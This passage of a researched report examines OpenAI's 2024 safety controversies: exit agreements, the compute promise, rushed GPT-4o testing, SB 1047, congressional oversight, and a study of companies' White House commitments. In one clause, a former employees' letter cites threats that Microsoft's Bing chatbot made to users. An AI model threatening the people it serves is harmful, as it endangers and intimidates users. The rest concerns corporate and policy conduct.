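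John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder, but he had also left by late August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on long-term safety had left.

The complaint about computing power is more specific. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six unnamed sources who said the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

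One of the six said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the computing power coming in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken the promise by May 2024, because it had more than three years left to keep it. But it had just disbanded the team meant to use the computing power, and it does not appear to have explained how it would provide the rest.

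The sources also disagreed about whether the November crisis was to blame for the team's shortage of computing power. Five said the shortage became worse afterwards, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problem had existed from the start. If so, the shortage would probably have happened even if nobody had tried to fire Altman.

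### The exit agreements

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in mid-May that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it, according to her article as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said he was giving up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

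Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he was embarrassed by it, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on this. According to Business Insider's summary, Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and several passages gave that company almost unlimited power to take shares back. His signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he had read those passages or knew how OpenAI was using them against people who left. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working for Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

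On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

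This is the best documented of the 2024 controversies, because reporters had the documents and OpenAI conceded the main point. A former employee who had seen careless safety work risked losing a fortune by talking about it, so the lack of public complaints in earlier years is weak evidence about how careful OpenAI was.

### Johansson's voice

Johansson had played an AI in the film *Her*. She said that in September 2023 Altman asked to use her voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. She said he asked again shortly before OpenAI demonstrated its new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. The demonstration used a voice called Sky that many listeners thought sounded like her.

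OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it had hired another actress and that any resemblance was a coincidence. The Washington Post later reported evidence that supported the company's account of the casting. Many people still found the coincidence hard to believe because Altman had approached Johansson twice. The dispute was about an actress's rights and Altman's credibility, and it had no bearing on whether OpenAI tested its models for dangerous abilities.

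### A right to warn

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

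The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this. They said the companies know a great deal about their models' dangers but have little obligation to share it. They argued that until governments can oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking. They also raised the problem Toner later described, that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct.

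They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish critics by interfering with their equity.
2. Give staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
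4. Do not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should use it first. Their list of principles is an odd remedy because it relies on more voluntary commitments from companies they did not trust to volunteer information. But a company that accepted the first principle would make its other promises easier to check.

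Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, found the accusations lacking in detail. He noted in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint to The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Toner later told the Senate about a release in India that had bypassed the two companies' joint safety board. Newton accepted that the agreements might explain the lack of detail, but he was frustrated that the signatories said so little about what safe development would involve. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

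### A week to test GPT-4o

In July The Washington Post gave a more concrete account of commercial pressure. Three people told the newspaper that OpenAI's leaders had pressed the safety team to quickly complete a new procedure for testing whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, so that GPT-4o could launch on schedule in May. The tests took one week. According to the Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

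A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which handles these tests, confirmed that the schedule was tight but said the team completed the work. According to Windows Central, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied that the company had cut corners. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have been reckless, or that its managers might have thought the dangers of existing models were exaggerated.

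Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) described the rushed safety testing as undermining the July 2023 pledge to the White House. But a breach is hard to show, because the pledge required companies to test their models and set no minimum time for doing so. A White House spokeswoman said only that President Biden expected the companies to meet their commitments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

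### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. In a letter to its chair dated 1 July, they asked the agency to act quickly against agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators, the Associated Press (2024) reported. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards, and they asked for a fine for each improper agreement, according to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*.

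OpenAI answered that it had already removed the terms that barred criticism, but this did not settle whether the earlier agreements had broken the law. The complaint and the Post's article prompted several senators to write to Altman. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, so the claim that OpenAI acted illegally remains an allegation.

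### How seven stories became one

Newton made the most useful comparison between OpenAI and other companies. He had watched Meta, Google and Twitter hire idealistic people to build safeguards into their products and give that work priority for a while. Then executives lost interest, commercial goals took over and the teams lost their funding. Some employees protested in public. The companies broke up the teams and announced that the work was now everyone's responsibility. Newton connected this pattern to Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Meta, and to Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google fired.

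In his account, the November crisis committed OpenAI to becoming a conventional start-up, and the people who disagreed then began to leave.

The end of the Superalignment team fits Newton's pattern well, as does the end of OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company created in September 2024 to promote its stated purpose of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI later disbanded that team and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. But the comparison cannot show how much less safe the products became, because a company can move specialists into other teams and still use their work. Newton's examples from other companies also mostly concerned harms that had already happened, whereas Superalignment was preparing for systems that did not yet exist.

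Vox counted at least seven people working on the safety of future AI who had left OpenAI since November 2023, and its sources attributed the departures to a loss of trust in Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) saw the resignations as a sign of what had been at stake in the November boardroom fight. He may be right about the consequences of the fight, since people who cared most about the board's mission had reason to leave after the board lost, but the resignations don't explain why the board fired Altman.

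In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, collected many of these complaints in the OpenAI Files. They drew on court papers, press reports, open letters and social media posts, and called for changes to OpenAI's governance and leadership, according to Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership* (2025). A collection like this helps readers compare what OpenAI's leaders said at different times, and it would be unreasonable to consider each story in isolation.

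Treating the controversies as one case can also make the evidence look more independent than it is. Kokotajlo was one of the researchers who left, the best-known person to refuse the exit agreement, an organiser of the June letter and the source of the estimate that nearly half of the safety staff had gone. William Saunders is counted among the departures and also signed the letter. The SEC complaint was largely about agreements that Vox had already exposed. The seven stories therefore provide fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence. The company's own documents are more valuable here because we can use them without having to trust its critics.

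### What each episode is evidence of

| Episode | Type | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Departures and the end of Superalignment | Weak internal process | Nobody disputes the events, but OpenAI and Leike described the reasons differently |
| 20 percent of computing power | Broken public promise | Six unnamed sources agree on the shortfall; the deadline and method of counting were vague |
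| Exit agreements | Suppressed criticism | Documents, an apology and a change of policy |
| Johansson's voice | Unrelated to safety | OpenAI denies imitating her |
| Right to Warn letter | Suppressed criticism | Public testimony with few specific incidents |
| GPT-4o testing | Weak internal process | OpenAI staff confirm the tight schedule; the company denies cutting corners |
| SEC complaint | Suppressed criticism | No public finding |

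Only OpenAI's promise of computing power fits the simplest version of the case against voluntary safety, in which a company makes a public commitment and does not keep it. It is a good example because the promise was expensive and included a number. But OpenAI left the terms so loose that people inside the team couldn't say what they were entitled to. An outside auditor would have had the same trouble unless someone first made OpenAI define the promise.

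The exit agreements support a different argument, that outsiders can rely on voluntary commitments only if they can learn when a company has broken them. Departing employees are one of the best sources of that information, and OpenAI had made it very expensive for them to talk. It removed the terms within days of the first article, without any new law. Publicity worked in this case, but only after Kokotajlo had risked a great deal of money.

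The launch date seems to have determined how long the safety team had to test GPT-4o, which supports a claim about incentives. The hurried testing is weaker evidence of a broken promise, because the team did run the tests.

Johansson's complaint and the question of whether Altman knew about the equity terms mainly concern his character. His character also matters to safety when a safety process depends on his word. In May 2026 Mira Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. If Murati is right, one false statement from a chief executive could have been enough to get a model past an internal check. A legal requirement to hold the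 review would at least have made such a statement riskier.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Two of the 13 signatories had worked at Google DeepMind, but they described no incident there.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature gave critics a chance to turn the complaints into law. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before most of the controversies became public. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

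- test whether a model could cause critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure or help with a biological weapon;
- publish a safety and security protocol and submit it to the state attorney general;
- be able to shut down models under their direct control;
- refrain from punishing employees who reported serious risks to the attorney general.

California's vetoed AI safety bill would have let the attorney general hold a developer liable if its model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

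In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but opposed the bill. Kwon, who signed it, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He said states that tried to do the same work would compete for scarce specialists. He warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and he preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. He cited the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House as one of the federal efforts already under way.

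Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon's letter objected to giving the attorney general and a new state board responsibility for national security risks, but it did not argue that the required tests or safety plans were unreasonable.

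Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former employees, answered Kwon a day later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. As evidence they listed the exit agreements, the release of GPT-4 in India, threats Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users, a security breach and the departures of safety researchers. They did not mention Johansson's voice, the 20 percent promise or the testing of GPT-4o.

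They also wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for leaking. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi summarised Aschenbrenner's account of a memo he had written about security, but warned that it was only one side of the story and that OpenAI had not yet responded.

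Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe. They said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system, and they doubted the companies' safety processes could cope with one.

Their best argument was that OpenAI and other developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements, in commitments made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would make developers show the public that they were keeping those commitments and create consequences if they were not. A company that already intends to test its models should have little extra work to do to comply with a law requiring those tests. OpenAI's opposition to the bill therefore raised doubts about how seriously it took its commitments.

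This doesn't quite follow, because a company can sincerely intend to test its models and still fear lawsuits over honest mistakes or a different set of rules in every state. Anthropic, which had made the same White House commitments, asked for changes to the bill and then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. So OpenAI's position on binding rules did not represent the whole industry's.

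The bill would have dealt with some of the 2024 complaints better than others. It would have protected employees who warned the attorney general about a dangerous model, and a published protocol would have let outsiders compare it with the testing of GPT-4o. It would not have required OpenAI to reserve computing power for long-term research or prevented Sutskever and Leike from leaving.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly to how it decided which models to cover (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules informed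 by an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable. He was also willing to consider a California-only approach. He did not defend voluntary safety, and he did not mention OpenAI, the former employees or the bill's protections for whistleblowers. We can therefore infer little from the veto about whether the year's controversies had persuaded him that companies needed outside supervision, and it is a poor precedent for arguing that they do not.

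In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He later introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. AIWI counts the dispute over OpenAI's agreements among the influences on the law.

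The June 2024 letter asked AI companies for four promises. In December 2025, a coalition of organisations and individuals cited it in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which asked Congress not to override state rules on AI. By then, states had put whistleblower safeguards into law, where companies could not withdraw them, and the coalition used the letter to defend those safeguards.

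## 2023 and 2024: how members of the US Congress used the crisis

Several members of Congress called for federal rules within days of Altman's dismissal. Over the following year, other members wrote to OpenAI asking for documents, and a Senate subcommittee heard from former insiders. Congress has not passed a law on the safety of large AI models, although California now has. Letters and hearings can get information from a company, change what it does or help to pass a law, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

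### The first remarks

While Altman was still out, Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that he saw more need than ever for Congress to establish "some rules of the road". Altman had spent much of 2023 explaining AI to Congress, and Axios thought his removal would remind lawmakers not to depend on one person to understand the technology.

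At an event on 28 November, Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, called for guardrails because control of such a powerful technology could change hands without warning, according to Axios' *Klobuchar*. Benifei had made much the same objection in Brussels to promises that depend on one leader. But the bills Klobuchar went on to promote concerned platforms that favour their own products, payment for journalism, and AI in elections. None would have affected who ran OpenAI or how it tested its models.

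Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said on 27 November that OpenAI's board should disclose its concerns, and he raised the possibility of a letter or a hearing, according to The Daily Wire (2023). He assumed the concerns were about safety and mentioned the Q* story, though he admitted that this was speculation. He also favoured a federal agency that could license AI where appropriate, but considered AI's effect on inequality "the bigger issue". Republicans controlled the House, so Khanna could not have called an official hearing on his own.

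Axios noted at the time that few of their colleagues joined in. An unnamed Democratic staffer had given one possible reason the week before, saying that policymakers responded to what the companies were making, not to changes in their leadership. The staffer expected some other company to become the new "poster child" for AI. Basing laws on what companies make is sensible, and it implies that the crisis should not have changed federal policy very much.

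### Five senators ask about OpenAI's promises

By the summer of 2024 Congress had more to ask about. On 22 July, ten days after The Washington Post's article on the testing of GPT-4o, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman 12 questions. Warner and two other Democrats, Ben Ray Luján and Peter Welch, signed the letter too, as did Angus King, an independent. The letter, available from the U.S. Senate (2024), does not mention Altman's dismissal. It is mainly about what OpenAI had promised in public. The senators asked:

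- whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, which Fortune (2024) had reported it was not keeping;
- whether it would stop enforcing agreements that barred former staff from criticising it, and remove any other terms that could punish critics;
- whether government agencies could test its next foundation model before release;
- how it planned to meet its commitments to the White House.

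They also asked about theft of models, outside testing and monitoring after release. They asked whether OpenAI itself followed the rules it set for its suppliers, who had to offer whistleblowers a way to report concerns without fear of reprisal.

The senators wanted OpenAI to answer by 13 August but could not compel it to. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of a committee, and did not threaten a subpoena. By ignoring five senators, OpenAI would have risked bad publicity and perhaps the loss of some goodwill the next time it wanted to influence a bill.

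Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July, well before the deadline. He said OpenAI would keep its promise about computing power and would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to NDTV. He also pointed to a new safety and security committee that was reviewing the company's processes. On outside testing, OpenAI told the senators it had consulted more than 100 external experts about the risks of GPT-4o, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

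Kwon's answer about computing power was less reassuring than it sounded. He wrote that the 20 percent had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because it said many teams would contribute. But it dedicated the computing power to controlling AI much smarter than people, a narrower purpose than "AI safety". The promise is far easier to keep if routine safety work on current products counts toward it. Kwon also gave no schedule and did not say how much OpenAI had used so far. The senators had made the question easier for him to answer by asking about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources in general, when the company had promised 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023.

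Kwon also avoided the senators' question about tender offers, the organised sales in which employees of a private company can sell their shares. He replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. But a former employee whom OpenAI excluded from these sales might keep every share and still be unable to turn any of them into cash.

The reply was more informative about government testing. OpenAI was working toward an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, early access to its next model. By mid-September the institute had announced agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The senators' letter may have prompted OpenAI to discuss the plan publicly, but it probably didn't cause OpenAI's agreement, since Altman described negotiations that were already under way.

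### Grassley's questions about silence

On 1 August, Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, raised a narrower concern that OpenAI's agreements might stop employees from giving regulators information they could legally disclose (Grassley, 2024). He cited the complaint to the SEC, the employees' open letter of June and the rushed testing of GPT-4o. He had been warning about restrictive nondisclosure agreements for more than a decade, mostly at federal agencies.

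He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, how often employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. The whistleblowers alleged that staff needed the company's consent to share confidential information with the government, so records of employees asking for consent would have been good evidence that they believed they needed it.

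Grassley signed as the ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, its most senior member from the minority party. Ranking members can't normally issue a subpoena without support from the majority. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July, and his spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had not yet provided them.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the newspaper that the company's policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. She said OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement agreements in May and had since updated its documents. Altman made a similar statement on X. These statements partly answered Grassley's first question but did not give the number of employee requests or SEC investigations.

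### Warren and Trahan cite the dismissal

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, made the most direct use of the boardroom crisis. On 8 August 2024, they wrote that they needed information from OpenAI "to understand whether federal intervention may be necessary". Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) lists Altman's dismissal among episodes in which OpenAI had reportedly put profit before safety, beginning with the release of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft first denied and later admitted.

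The members of Congress claimed that the board had removed Altman partly over concerns about commercialising advances too early, citing a November 2023 Reuters article about the supposed AI breakthrough. The article was weak support even then, because WilmerHale's findings had already contradicted the claim. The members had stronger evidence in Toner's account of Altman withholding information, because a company's assurances are less credible if its own directors could not rely on them.

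Warren and Trahan also raised Altman's outside investments, which had played little part in the debate. The Wall Street Journal had valued them at $2.8 billion or more. He owned 7.6 percent of Reddit, and his stake gained $69 million in value when Reddit's share price rose on the announcement of a deal for OpenAI to train its models on Reddit's content. OpenAI had also signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which he had invested. Warren and Trahan thought that such deals could encourage him to release products quickly regardless of safety, but that connection is speculative. The deals are clearer evidence that a chief executive can profit from decisions his board is supposed to supervise, even if he owns no shares in the company.

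The best part of their letter follows up on Kwon's reply. Kwon had mentioned an anonymous hotline that OpenAI introduced in March 2024. They asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what had happened as a result and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used it. Kwon had also said that the employee handbook protected people who spoke to the government, and they asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. They requested a list of every time a product had bypassed safety checks and a chart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked whether the planned agreement with the AI Safety Institute would allow the institute to delay or stop a launch.

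Congress would have learned far more from full answers than from another assurance that OpenAI took safety seriously. But Warren and Trahan had no more power to compel answers than Schatz did. Like him, they signed as individual members and mentioned no subpoena. They asked for a response by 22 August, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

### Former insiders at the Senate

On 17 September the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". It was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Toner testified about fragile internal guardrails. The other three witnesses had worked at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

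William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February after three years there, during which he worked on the research that became Superalignment. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he explained that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". He told the senators that OpenAI often promised customers a release date first, and that the date then determined how much safety work it could do. This matches what the Post reported about GPT-4o. Saunders left before that launch, so his testimony suggests that the rushed tests in May were not a single lapse.

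Saunders's most alarming claim was that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the White House that it would guard its unreleased models against insiders. Saunders did not say whether the weaknesses lasted beyond that date, so his testimony does not establish that OpenAI broke the promise. But it does show how little the public could learn about whether OpenAI was keeping such a promise.

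Saunders told the senators that the same incentives applied throughout the industry. He wanted the law to require independent testing before and after release, with shared results, and to establish an oversight body and a clear place for whistleblowers to go. But his direct experience was of OpenAI, and the evidence about other companies came mainly from the next two witnesses.

Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru, said in *Written Testimony* (2024) that Google's promotions and raises rewarded people for launching things. Foresight counted for little, she wrote, because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She and her colleagues responded by inventing the model card, a kind of document that France, Germany and Italy later wanted to make compulsory. Employees could launch a model card, so they could get credit for thinking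 about a model's risks.

This is a small example of self-governance working, because Mitchell found a way to make careful work fit the company's incentives. She didn't think it was enough. Rigorous study of training data and routine analysis of foreseeable harms had not "organically emerged" from industry or universities, so she asked the government to fund research and require documentation. She also told the senators that companies benefited from being able to say they had safety teams, but that managers usually left these teams out of critical decisions. Her account of promotions may be better evidence for the incentive argument than Altman's dismissal, because it describes the everyday choices of thousands of employees and doesn't depend on what a few directors were thinking.

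David Evan Harris worked on election security and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. "Voluntary self-regulation is a myth," he said, according to Hendrix's transcript. His main example was Facebook's decision in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok supplied the viral videos instead, and by 2024 Facebook and Instagram were promoting similar videos to win back users. Harris concluded that when one company acts responsibly, a less responsible one takes its place.

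That is a reason to impose the same rules on every competitor, though TikTok may well have grown quickly whatever Facebook did. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, asked whether all companies were cutting their safety teams, Harris complicated his own story by saying that one company, TikTok, had been hiring many of the people its rivals dismissed.

Harris also described a pledge by several AI companies to keep child sexual abuse images out of AI models. Researchers at Stanford had reported in December 2023 that the training data of one widely used image generator contained thousands of such images. Harris said that copies of that generator were still available on sites run by companies he believed had signed the pledge, including Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. Mitchell said she had not known this. She added that companies needed the government's help to search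 for the images, because searching can itself be illegal. Stricter enforcement of the pledge would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, compared AI with social media, where companies had asked for trust and, in his view, failed to protect children. He insisted that he was not singling out OpenAI. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the hearing would start to test the "rosy" promises of executives who had a financial interest in what they told Congress. The two senators had already proposed a framework with licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body and liability for harm, and Blumenthal asked the witnesses how to strengthen it.

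Others connected the testimony to different bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said big technology companies had shown that they would not protect people's information, and she called for a national privacy law that would override state laws. Klobuchar returned to journalism and election deepfakes. Senators from both parties agreed that they couldn't rely on the companies, but they did not necessarily want the same law.

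Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked how the government could regulate an industry that the companies understood better than it did. Mitchell thought the government could hire the necessary experts, but she acknowledged that technology companies were offering them million-dollar packages. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a licence would do and why existing contract and liability law was not enough. Harris compared AI developers to doctors and lawyers, who can lose the right to practise if they violate their profession's code, but offered only general principles for an AI code, such as not harming people or discriminating against them.

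All four witnesses favoured more regulation, and the panel included no company representative to dispute their testimony. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and their specific accounts of what they saw at work are more useful than their shared conclusion.

### Information, conduct and law

Congress obtained some information: Kwon put OpenAI's interpretation of the 20 percent promise on record in his letter, and Saunders described security weaknesses that outsiders could not have found. But the senators and representatives who wrote to OpenAI mostly received assurances instead of the most useful things they had requested, which were counts, contracts and internal records. The problem remained two years later. In a letter to Altman on 2 September 2026, Representative Greg Casar called a reply about cybersecurity incidents "insufficient" because it left out the logs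 he had requested (Casar, 2026).

The evidence that Congress changed OpenAI's conduct is weaker. The company had abandoned its harshest exit terms in May 2024, two months before Schatz wrote. It sent staff a further message and updated its documents in July. By then the complaint to the SEC had become public and Grassley's office had begun asking for records, so either may have contributed. The letters' clearest effect was to make OpenAI repeat its new policy to senators, who could embarrass the company if it broke that commitment.

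The whistleblower complaints led to a bill. On 15 May 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Schatz, Hawley, Blackburn, Klobuchar and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). All of them except Coons had written to Altman or questioned the insiders the year before. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, planned to lead a matching bill in the House. In his announcement, Grassley justified the bill by pointing to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies (Senator Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

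The bill would protect employees who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about dangerous flaws. An employee who faced retaliation could get the job back and twice the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Because the bill covers security vulnerabilities as well as violations, it would partly meet Saunders's request to protect people who report dangers that may not be illegal. Employees could use it to report weaknesses like those he described at OpenAI. It would not require companies to test their models or give anyone the power to stop a release.

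Even this modest bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and Grassley now chaired the Judiciary Committee, but that committee did not have jurisdiction over it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter recorded no action after the referral, and the bill does not appear to have become law since.

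As of early December 2026, Congress has also not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models or enacted the licensing system that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. Employees of large developers in California have had more success with their state legislature, which gave them whistleblower protections in SB 53.

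## Broken boards and broken promises: what checks of company commitments found

Five senators questioned OpenAI about its promises in July 2024. They did not need to bring up Altman's dismissal, because whether a company broke its promises is a separate question from whether its board failed.

A board fails when its directors cannot use the control they have on paper. The evidence for that is who voted, whether the decision lasted, and whether the directors could find out what the company was doing. A company breaks a safety promise when it does less than it publicly said it would. To show this, an outsider needs the wording of the promise, a standard or date to measure against, and a record of what the company did.

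A board crisis and a broken promise can each happen without the other. OpenAI's staff could have gone on testing models and writing safety reports throughout the November 2023 crisis, no matter who was chief executive. A board in full control of its company can also decide that a promise is too burdensome and drop it. A company that does this openly, before the promise falls due, has arguably not broken its word, but the people who relied on the promise are not much better off than if it had.

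### Sixteen companies and the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. Public reporting, for example, became seven indicators, including whether a company reported its model's limitations.

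Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using what the company had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. The scorers agreed 76 percent of the time and settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent. So OpenAI had the best public record of keeping its promises to the White House, a year after the industry's best-known board failure happened there.

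That record covers only what OpenAI chose to publish. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, so the reported shortfall in the Superalignment team's computing power could not lower the company's score. They also gave a company credit for a constructive step even if it had done something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI still missed the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned.

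The method can also make companies look worse than they are. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only the promise about public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. This matters most for the promise to secure model weights, which had the lowest average score. That average is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its results section, because the data company Palantir gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have excellent security and a good reason not to describe it, and others develop few models and so have few weights to protect.

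Some high scores are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, but half of the 16 did not make models that produce sound or images and could still get the points.

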